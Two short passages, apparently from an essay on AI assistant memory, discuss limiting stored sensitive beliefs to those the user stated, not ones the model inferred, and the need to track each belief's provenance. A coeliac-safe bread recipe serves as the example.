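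A narrower rule would allow sensitive beliefs that the user stated and wants remembered, and exclude those that the model inferred. It would keep "I have coeliac disease" and reject a diagnosis based on recipe requests. The software can enforce this rule only if the source of each belief is available when it writes the entry. If the model mislabels an inference as a user statement, the filter will let it through. So even a company that wants to keep no sensitive inferences has to track provenance, at least until it decides what to store.

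When the answer matters for safety, the assistant can ask whether the loaf has to be safe for someone with coeliac disease. If the baker says yes, the assistant could write the recipe without knowing whether the loaf is for the baker or a guest.
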